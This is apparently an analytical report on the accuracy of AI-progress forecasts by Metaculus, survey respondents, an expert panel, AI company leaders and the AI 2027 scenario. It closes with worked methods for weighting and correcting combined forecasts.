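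A critic described Metaculus's yes-or-no AI forecasts as "near chance". Metaculus replied that even a perfect judge of probabilities scores poorly on uncertain events, averaging 0.24 on those with a 40% chance. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, those probabilities still scored worse than the actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The score therefore doesn't show that the forecasts were bad, but 64 questions are too few to show that they were well calibrated.

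Favoring people with good track records improved the score by 12% on yes-or-no questions but worsened it by 7% on numerical ones. A track record is a better reason to trust someone than fame is, but it didn't help consistently on these questions. The adjustment away from 50% could have caused part of either difference.

An outside analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), was less favorable. It covered 69 resolved questions from a contest with prize money. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread over the possible answers, but their average score was well below Metaculus's usual level for numerical questions.

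Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because opposite errors canceled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI tests and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Participants in the 2022 tournament also made opposite errors, underestimating AI and overestimating climate technology. Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the overestimates, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

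Metaculus's long-range forecasts have also been unstable. Alexander describes a question about when a fairly undemanding form of general AI will arrive. The forecast date fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, rose by about 15 years over the next year or so, and fell again in April 2022. Alexander could find almost no reason for the rise.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts about the following year are easier. The website AI Digest surveyed AI enthusiasts for such forecasts from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the actual results.

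| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
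| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five AI tests and missed the other three by 7 to 20 percentage points, which is a good record given how far the scores rose. The revenue forecast was much worse. The low starting figure that Cotra noticed explains only part of the error, since tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

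The accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, the model behind the jump in the best score a week after Cotra's forecast. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterward, so combining the two groups produced a forecast closer to the result than either group's.

Respondents were also less accurate on three yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI's models would reach a higher risk level in the company's own safety framework. They gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. All three happened, so their Brier score was 0.26, about the same as they would have scored by answering 50% each time.

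About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five AI tests, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the respondents' confidence was about right. They were overconfident about revenue, the quantity that depended most on customers, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

AI Digest's respondents weren't typical AI researchers. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted AI's test results much more accurately than superforecasters did in 2022, but they were forecasting only one year ahead and had already seen several years of fast progress.

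Two well-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who often ranks near the top in other tournaments, came 14th. But Epoch AI named them as examples of respondents with strong credentials and didn't say how many equally well-known people finished lower. Measuring the effect of prominence would require listing the well-known entrants before looking at the scores.

### Thinking style on AI questions

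The published results of these surveys and tournaments don't compare foxes with hedgehogs, so they provide no evidence on whether Tetlock's main finding about political experts holds for AI.

Epoch AI's comparison of people with different AI timelines comes closest. On the five AI tests, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 had a slightly better average score than those who expected it sooner. The difference was 0.07 on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant. But people can reach the same timeline in different ways. A hedgehog might expect AGI in 2028 because of one theory about computing power, or never expect it because of one theory about the human mind.

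The institute selected the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament for past accuracy, not thinking style, and the experts who beat them on AI knew more about the subject. The result therefore also doesn't show that foxes are bad at forecasting AI. A proper test would give AI specialists a questionnaire about how they think, then score them on many AI questions, including some where progress turned out to be slow.

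### Why skill at geopolitics may not carry over

About 1.5% of the volunteers who enter forecasting tournaments are superforecasters, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). Typical questions ask whether a country will enter a recession within a year or whether a president will win reelection. Most of the dramatic events in tournament questions, such as coups and wars, do not happen. Someone can do well on these questions by identifying the few events that will occur, by giving low probabilities to all of them, or both. Only the first skill is likely to help in a field where large changes are common, but tournament organizers select people by their total scores, which combine the two.

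Forecasters who carefully study past trends can still be misled when they move from a slow field to a fast one. Suppose one quantity rose from 100 to 102 last year and another rose from 1 to 3. The table shows what three simple rules predict for three years from now.

| Rule | Slow quantity, now 102 | Fast quantity, now 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 102 | 3 |
| Adds the same amount each year | 108 | 9 |
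| Grows by the same percentage each year | 108.2 | 81 |

Choosing between the last two rules makes almost no difference for the slow quantity, and assuming no change gives an error of only about 6%, so a forecaster can work on such questions for years without learning which rule to use. The choice of rule matters more than anything else for the fast quantity.

No single forecasting rule works for all of AI, either. The combined revenue of the three AI companies grew by about 375% in 2025, faster than most respondents' trend lines. Test scores can't keep growing like that because they can't exceed 100%. Some respondents expected the recent rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified to continue until the test was nearly solved, and their forecasts were too high. Judging when a trend is likely to change takes some knowledge of the subject, which may be why the experts in the 2022 tournament forecast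 AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters.

Superforecasters may since have become less cautious about AI. In spring 2026, those on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave about the same median forecast as the experts for the length of the tasks AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. But within weeks, a new model came close to both groups' medians.

Some of the 2022 forecasts will provide another test in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped run the 2012–13 survey, will say by then that AGI exists.

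## Company leaders and expert panels on the same events

The heads of AI companies make most of their forecasts in interviews and essays, so nobody has compared their accuracy with that of an expert panel on the same set of questions. The closest comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer precise questions about many of the subjects company leaders discuss. Some of those questions now have results.

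### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues looked for experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and AI policy. Their lists included highly cited authors, people who had worked on the largest AI models, and staff at institutes such as Brookings and RAND. After three surveys, 339 experts had completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. The same questions were also answered by 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

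Only about 7% of the experts on the lists took part. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of participants. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and their main results stayed the same. But weighting can't replace knowledge that is missing from the panel, and the people most likely to have used unreleased models were the ones who didn't take part.

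Each survey has five or six questions. For an event, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three numbers that they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert answered 9%, 18% and 28%. Experts earn about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

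### The gap between the panel and the leaders

Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. They acknowledged that they couldn't directly compare the leaders' statements with the panel's questions. As evidence, they contrasted Musk's statements about jobs with the panel's forecast of slight growth in white-collar work. They also cited a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. According to the first version of the paper, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the "slow" one a 28% chance.

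The experts had not given those probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert's answer can be very different from the probability she gives the scenario. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 15% would choose it if it didn't. She should then expect 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, of the panel to choose "rapid".

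The institute corrected the paper, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But at least one panelist admitted he had misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% may mix answers to two questions. The critic also objected that the "slow" scenario is very ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, and panelists who expected less had no slower scenario to choose.

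This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but the company leaders still expected AGI sooner than the panel did. The panel's median date for AGI, given in spring 2026, was 2050, while even Hassabis, the most cautious of the four leaders quoted earlier, expected something like AGI by about 2035.

The panel has since moved slightly toward the leaders. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Most respondents changed their forecast by one level or less, but about 15% raised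 it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

### What the panel got wrong

The table compares forecasts with results. Most of the forecasts are expert medians, but the revenue forecast comes from the superforecasters, and the economic growth forecast comes from a separate survey that some of the same researchers ran.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
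| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 14% by the end of 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
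| Work assisted by generative AI | About 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| White-collar jobs in the United States | 2% growth from 2025 to 2030 | Still open, with no large effect of AI yet |
| US economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2030 | Still open, with no large effect of AI yet |

The FrontierMath forecast is the clearest miss. The best score at the time of the survey was 19%. For the score to reach 75% at the end of 2030, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems would have needed to double about every 18 months. It actually doubled about every ten weeks. Todd, who sits on the panel, made a similar mistake and partly blames the way he read test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

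The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The panel answered that question in late 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterward. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, so the panel's forecast was too low in any case.

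The panel's forecast of task length was still too cautious in 2026, after a year of surprises. METR estimates how long its software tasks would take a skilled person, and panelists predicted the length at which AI would succeed 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. One panelist had written in 2025 that task lengths were growing four- to tenfold a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. At those rates, the figure would reach 4.0 to 7.5 hours by the end of December, but the median expert predicted 3.4. Todd's forecast of six hours seems to be on track.

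Forecasters who follow AI closely had the same trouble. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra predicted in mid-January 2026 how long a task AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and by early March she thought her number was clearly too low.

The panel's forecast for work also looks too low, but it started from a doubtful estimate. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that AI had assisted an estimated 2% of work hours in November 2024. The researchers who made that estimate later changed it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that AI use would double. If the midpoint is right, AI use grew by only about 40%, so these panelists would have overestimated its growth even though their forecast was below the result.

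The panel greatly underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve and how much the companies would earn. It may have been about right on how quickly AI changes ordinary work, and its forecasts for jobs and growth look reasonable so far.

Some forecasters did anticipate the progress of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the AI Digest survey's median of 40% for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, although respondents answered about six months before the panel began. Todd's August 2025 forecast, which he calls more bullish than most on the panel, was 32% for the end of 2026. The survey's respondents were AI enthusiasts not chosen for their citations, and they came closer than most of the experts, who had more information.

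### Todd's verdict on the leaders

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly the only group to be too optimistic, and "only a little". He suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

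Todd has a stake in this verdict. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing what company heads told him. If the leaders were nearly right, so was he. On the other hand, he publishes his own failures. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the ranges he gave and two were far too slow, and he warns that his forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high. (Having been too cautious is also a comfortable thing to confess for someone accused of hype.)

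Todd's verdict seems to conflict with the one at AI Forecast Ledger because they use different criteria. Todd judges a forecast by how late the predicted event was, while the ledger lists a forecast as missed if the event didn't happen by its deadline. The ledger has settled one forecast each by Musk, Amodei and Altman, and lists all three as missed. The next table applies Todd's rule to the leaders' statements. He stated the rule only for predictions looking about six months ahead, so applying it to longer ones is an assumption.

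| Claim | Latest date | If it takes three times as long | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | AI writes most code at leading AI companies, but not everywhere |
| Hassabis, January 2025: DeepMind solves a famous mathematics problem | Mid-2026 | Mid-2029 | OpenAI solved it in September 2026 |
| Altman, early 2025: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | True at some companies |
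| Musk, December 2024: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | True in some fields only |
| Anthropic, March 2025: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | About 2031 | Arguably true in mathematics |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% | 2030 | 2040 | No sign of it |

Todd's verdict is fair on the first three claims, because something close to what the leaders described did happen, though somewhat late and in a narrower form than a listener might have expected. The rule becomes very generous over longer periods, as the other three claims show. If a leader predicts something within five years and the rule allows 15, almost nobody will be able to call the forecast wrong while it still matters.

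Anthropic's prediction of AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners will be the first serious test of a longer-range forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* describes Anthropic as the only AI company with an official date for AGI. The company told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, in fields including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It repeated the forecast that September. There is now a strong case that AI systems meet this standard in mathematics and theoretical computer science. There is no comparable case yet for biology or engineering, and the deadline is a few months away.

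A deeper problem with comparing the leaders and the panel is that the panel had to forecast whatever the institute asked, while the leaders chose their own subjects. Nobody knows what Musk or Altman would have said about LiveCodeBench Pro or the share of taxi rides in driverless cars. The comparison shows which group's general picture of AI progress was more accurate, but it is less informative than a comparison of Brier scores would be.

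### How close AI 2027 came

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than the leaders' statements because it contains many dated numbers. Its authors at the AI Futures Project graded it themselves. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of events in the story took about a year and a half. The authors raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd cites a range of 70–90%.

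These averages combine errors in opposite directions. *AI 2027* had the top AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score at that point was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was expected. Revenue, however, grew faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

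If the 70–90% estimate is right, *AI 2027* was more accurate than the company leaders whose predicted six months turned out to be as many as 18. But the scenario's most dramatic part, in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent, hasn't been tested yet, and its authors don't expect it on the original schedule. By early 2026, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2029 for AI doing all coding, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The scenario's accuracy so far is good evidence about test scores and sales, but much weaker evidence about what happens after that.

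### Mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven open problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a second, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Hardly any forecasters had expected this so soon.

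| Forecaster | When | Forecast for one of the prize problems |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves one by about 2054 (median) |
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Within "a year or year and a half" |
| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute | June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about them |
| Experts on the panel | 2025 | AI solves one or substantially helps: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
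| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | December 2035 (median) |

The researchers in the first row had all published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was 2054, about 28 years too late. Small changes in wording had moved the dates in similar surveys by decades, so the exact year means little, but no plausible change in wording would have brought the median down to 2026.

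The panel had an easier event to forecast, because AI only had to help substantially. The event happened, so the median expert's Brier score is 0.81 on the 2027 question, 0.64 on the 2030 question and 0.16 on the 2040 question. A grader could call the same experts badly wrong or fairly good, depending on which deadline they used. The experts' most useful forecast was that it would probably happen by 2040, whereas the researchers had put it in the 2050s.

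Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) set the hardest conditions, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, which can take years. Only 17 people had made a forecast, and together they gave a 26.5% chance of publication before 2030. The forecast of 2035 therefore partly reflected how slowly journals work, and the question may stay open for some time. Still, it's hard to believe that many of the 17 expected OpenAI's solution three months before it came.

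In their written reasons, panelists who thought a solution likely most often mentioned Hassabis's statement that DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. They also pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising FrontierMath scores. Most panelists who gave low forecasts didn't mention Hassabis, and a few dismissed his claim as the kind of thing companies say. One cited the Clay institute's president instead. Another, a mathematician, argued that Olympiad problems take gifted students an afternoon and have known solution methods, whereas a prize problem can take a whole career.

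That argument was sensible, and Todd made much the same one when he gave 7%. He expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries, but the gap was smaller than almost anyone thought.

This is the best example so far of a famous person's forecast adding information to a panel's. Hassabis knew what his company was working on, and panelists who took him seriously moved their forecasts in the right direction. But another company solved the problem, about two months after his deadline, so his confidence may have come more from a general sense of how fast AI mathematics was improving than from knowing that DeepMind had nearly finished.

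Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of world-class AI mathematicians was one of the few that anticipated what happened. Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Both men are well known, so a reader in 2025 could not have told from fame alone which of them was right. Formal authority didn't help either, as the person whose institute awards the prizes was also wrong.

### Skill or a lucky bias

The leaders' good results all come from about 18 months, and they are closely related. A model that is better at reasoning will score higher on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, complete longer tasks, solve more open problems and bring in more revenue. If *n* results have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Six results with a correlation of 0.7, an invented but believable value, are worth about 1.3 independent results. The table of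 the panel's errors is therefore repeated evidence of one clear fact, that AI improved faster than the panel expected.

A forecaster who always expects fast progress will look skilled when progress is fast. AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Someone who had said every January from 2015 to 2025 that there was a 90% chance of this happening that year would have an almost perfect Brier score of 0.01 for 2025 alone, but an average of 0.74 over all 11 years, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Musk's repeated forecasts of AI smarter than any human somewhat resemble this, since the first of them came due in 2025 and failed.

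How accurate the leaders look depends on the period chosen, even within the last two years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how hopes faded during 2025, when models trained to reason became much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still couldn't book a flight or organize an event. Someone who judged the leaders' forecasts that winter by AI's performance on everyday tasks could reasonably have found them far too optimistic. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one, which was defensible but turned out badly.

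A forecaster who understands AI should give earlier dates to the events that happen earlier. There is some evidence that Hassabis can do this, since he expected a major result in mathematics within 18 months but AGI only in five to ten years. Amodei also expected the change in coding much sooner than the rise in unemployment. Musk expected nearly everything within a few years, including the end of all jobs. But each of them made only two or three statements that can be scored, which is too few to measure anyone's skill.

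The leaders' optimistic forecasts have been least accurate on jobs and growth. Amodei forecast unemployment of 10–20% within one to five years, and the first of those years ended in May 2026 with no sign of it. His forecast can still come true. But Todd, who thinks the leaders did well overall, agrees with most forecasters that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP so far. One panelist's explanation was that speeding up most of an economy makes the remaining slow parts more important, just as a jam in the Suez Canal costs more when there is more shipping. If so, the leaders may have correctly predicted what AI could do but expected it to affect the economy too soon.

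AI revenue complicates this, because it depends on customers as well as on models, and it grew faster than even the superforecasters on the panel expected. Customers are evidently quick to pay for AI. Whether that will soon change how many people companies employ is a separate question, and the panel's forecast on it can be checked in 2031.

### Fame, office and access

The leaders are famous, but they also run companies and see models before anyone else does. The panel allows a rough test of whether this access matters, because it includes industry employees whom few people have heard of. If seeing unreleased models made the leaders expect fast progress, these employees should have expected it too, but their forecasts didn't stand out. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between the four kinds of experts, and only 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference, when chance alone would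 produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the 76 people from industry worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and ordinary employees may know little about their company's best models, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that access explains the gap.

Access and control seem to help leaders forecast events at their own companies. OpenAI and Google both met targets that the skeptic Ed Zitron had ridiculed. Amodei's forecast about code came closest to being true inside the AI companies, where people like him decide which tools engineers use. These were short-range forecasts about matters the leaders could watch or influence, so they provide little evidence about how accurate the same people's views on national unemployment are.

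Commercial interest would lead company heads to give early dates whether or not they knew anything special. A reader replying to *The case for AGI by 2030*, a version of Todd's 2025 article, called them "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines and compared them to tobacco executives discussing the safety of tobacco. This is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Most other people underestimated the pace of progress, so a bias toward early dates would have made the leaders' forecasts more accurate in 2025 and 2026, though it will make them less accurate if AI progress slows down.

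Fame is the weakest explanation for the results. Marcus and Zitron have large audiences and underestimated AI badly. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were mostly unknown, and their forecasts for 2025 were among the best. *AI 2027* did well although none of its authors ran a company. The more accurate forecasters shared a prior expectation of fast progress, which they held for many different reasons.

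The leaders also differ considerably in accuracy. Hassabis and Musk are both famous heads of AI companies with products to sell. Hassabis was off by about two months in forecasting when a mathematics problem would be solved, though most researchers expected it to remain unsolved for decades. Musk has more than once missed his predicted date for AI smarter than any human.

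## How much weight to give each source

An official has to plan for the next few years before knowing whether Hassabis, Musk or the expert panel is right. Todd (2025) wrote that no experts can say when AGI will arrive, and that the available groups of experts have different weaknesses. The official therefore has to combine forecasts. The main options are to take a median or plain average, to give more weight to people with better records, and to correct for each source's usual errors before combining the forecasts.

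### Medians and plain averages

The median requires no information about anyone's record, and a few extreme answers hardly affect it. If five members of a 100-person panel change their forecasts from 20% to 99%, the average rises by about four percentage points, but the median may not move.

*The knowability of the future*, a preprint, is the largest test of aggregate forecasts. It covers about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three sites where people trade on future events (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). On a trading site, a contract that pays $1 if something happens and costs 70 cents implies a 70% chance. The preprint reports that the forecast probabilities matched how often events happened, even early on when information was scarce. The published version, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, adds that the forecasts had consistent errors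 in some important areas.

Blizovsky (2026), in *Research from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the sites gave probabilities that were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Correcting AI forecasts for the technology error would have lowered them, but most forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 and 2026 were already too low. A correction for a broad field can therefore make forecasts in one part of it less accurate.

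Aggregate forecasts are also of little use if the forecasters know little about the subject. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) found that traders' forecasts were worse than simple statistical rules. They point out that traders are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology.

### Weights based on past performance

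The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight experts when nobody can check their forecasts soon. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) describes giving each expert about ten extra questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organizers do or soon will. Experts answer with ranges, and get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the answer about as often as they should. If the true answers to seven of ten questions fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, that expert gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 110,000 times.

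*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) tested the method on 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. It set the weights using 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score combining calibration and narrowness. The gain came from narrowness, as the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was about three-quarters as high as with equal weights.

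Cooke has an interest in his own method, and other researchers have found less consistent results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 earlier studies but none when they expanded the sample to 40. Cooke argues that their test, which left out one question at a time, was biased against his method.

*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) measures how much each person improves the group's forecast. Suppose two panelists say 20% and a company leader says 80%, so the average is 40%. If the event happens, the group's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.36 with the leader and 0.64 without, so the leader improves it by 0.28. If the event doesn't happen, the leader makes the score worse by 0.12. The average of these changes over many questions shows whether a famous person's forecast adds information to a panel's, which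 accuracy alone doesn't show.

Budescu and Chen tried this on a website where volunteers forecast current events. They studied the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions and found that 220 of them improved the group's forecasts on average. The table shows the results converted to Brier scores.

| Whose forecasts, and how weighted | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The 220 who helped, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |
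| The 220 who helped, equal weights | 0.135 |
| All 420, equal weights | 0.163 |
| 220 people, weighted by their own past scores | 0.199 |
| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 0.227 |

Contribution weights reduced the error by 28% and beat equal weights on 71 of 90 later questions. Weights based on people's own past scores did worse than equal weights. Budescu and Chen expected past-score weights to work less well because people's forecasts tend to be similar. Nearly everyone scores well on some questions and badly on others, so a person's average score is a poor measure of what that person knows that the group doesn't.

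However, weighting forecasters by their past scores did help in the Good Judgment Project. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) covers eight groups of forecasters over two years. Weights based on past scores beat equal weights in seven of the eight groups, and contribution weights beat both in all eight. Past scores may have helped because each forecaster had answered at least 20 questions, which made their records more reliable.

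Weighting forecasters differently cannot make their combined forecast accurate if none of them has the relevant knowledge. Budescu and Chen tested contribution weights on professional forecasts from a European Central Bank survey and found that they improved the inflation forecasts by 7%. But on economic growth, both the weighted and unweighted forecasts scored worse than giving every range of outcomes the same probability. Only 27% of the forecasters improved the group's forecasts on both subjects, while 41% helped on one and hurt on the other. A good record of forecasting AI test scores may therefore be a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts about jobs.

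Prominence is not a good substitute for a track record of accurate forecasts. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, weighting experts by citations worked about as well as weighting them equally. In the few studies where experts ranked one another, the highest-ranked tended to perform worse.

### How many resolved questions the weights need

Cooke's method and Budescu and Chen's method both start from about ten resolved questions per person. In one analysis of the Good Judgment Project, 25 practice questions were enough to choose 20 forecasters whose combined forecasts were very accurate. *Validating the Contribution-Weighted Model* (Chen, Budescu and colleagues, 2016) found that Budescu and Chen's weights still worked with fewer forecasters and less information about their past performance.

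These numbers are enough to improve an average of many people, because mistakes in individual weights partly cancel out. Identifying the better of two forecasters takes far more questions. Suppose every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. After 25 questions, the better forecaster has only about a two-in-three chance of having the better Brier score. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 230 questions.

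No company leader has ten resolved forecasts with stated probabilities, let alone 230. Any weight given to a leader's forecasts, whether alone or relative to a panel's, is therefore a matter of judgment.

### A worked example in log-odds

Suppose three sources forecast whether AI will reach some research milestone by the end of 2029, three years from now. A company leader says 80%, an expert panel says 20%, and an independent forecaster whose past forecasts have scored well says 35%. One common way to combine these forecasts is to convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), take a weighted average, and convert the result back to a probability.

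| Source | Probability | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | 80% | 1.39 | 0.2 |
| Expert panel | 20% | −1.39 | 0.5 |
| Scored forecaster | 35% | −0.62 | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the leader's and the panel's forecasts cancel out and the average is −0.21, or about 45%. With the weights in the table, the average is −0.60, or about 35%. The panel gets the most weight because it combines many people's forecasts, and the leader, who has a commercial interest and a short record, gets the least. Another reader could defend different weights.

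Averaging the probabilities directly would give almost the same answers, 45% and 36.5%. The methods differ much more when someone is nearly certain. Musk once put a forecast's probability at "~100%". If a reader takes this as 99.9% and gives it the same weight as a panel's 20%, the log-odds method gives 94%, while a plain average gives 60%. At exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite and no other forecast affects the average. Averaging log-odds gives overconfident forecasts extra weight unless the reader first lowers them to about 95%.

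### Correcting for known errors

If a source usually errs in one direction, correcting its forecasts may work better than giving them less weight. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does this with its expert surveys. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median forecasts beside versions adjusted for their past pessimism, so readers who distrust the adjustment can ignore it.

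Company leaders' dates have tended to be too early and the panel's too late, at least for AI capabilities. Suppose events take twice as long as the leader expects and half as long as the panel expects. These factors are rough, but two is in the middle of Todd's rule that the leaders' "six months" meant six to 18 months. Suppose also that each source thinks the event is equally likely to happen in any year if it hasn't happened yet. The corrected probability is then

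1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>,

where *k* is 2 for the leader and 0.5 for the panel. The leader's 80% becomes 55%, because the reader now expects in three years what the leader expected in a year and a half. The panel's 20% becomes 36%. The scored forecaster stays at 35%.

| Correction | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| Leader only | 35% | 30% |
| Panel only | 52% | 45% |
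| Both | 42% | 39% |

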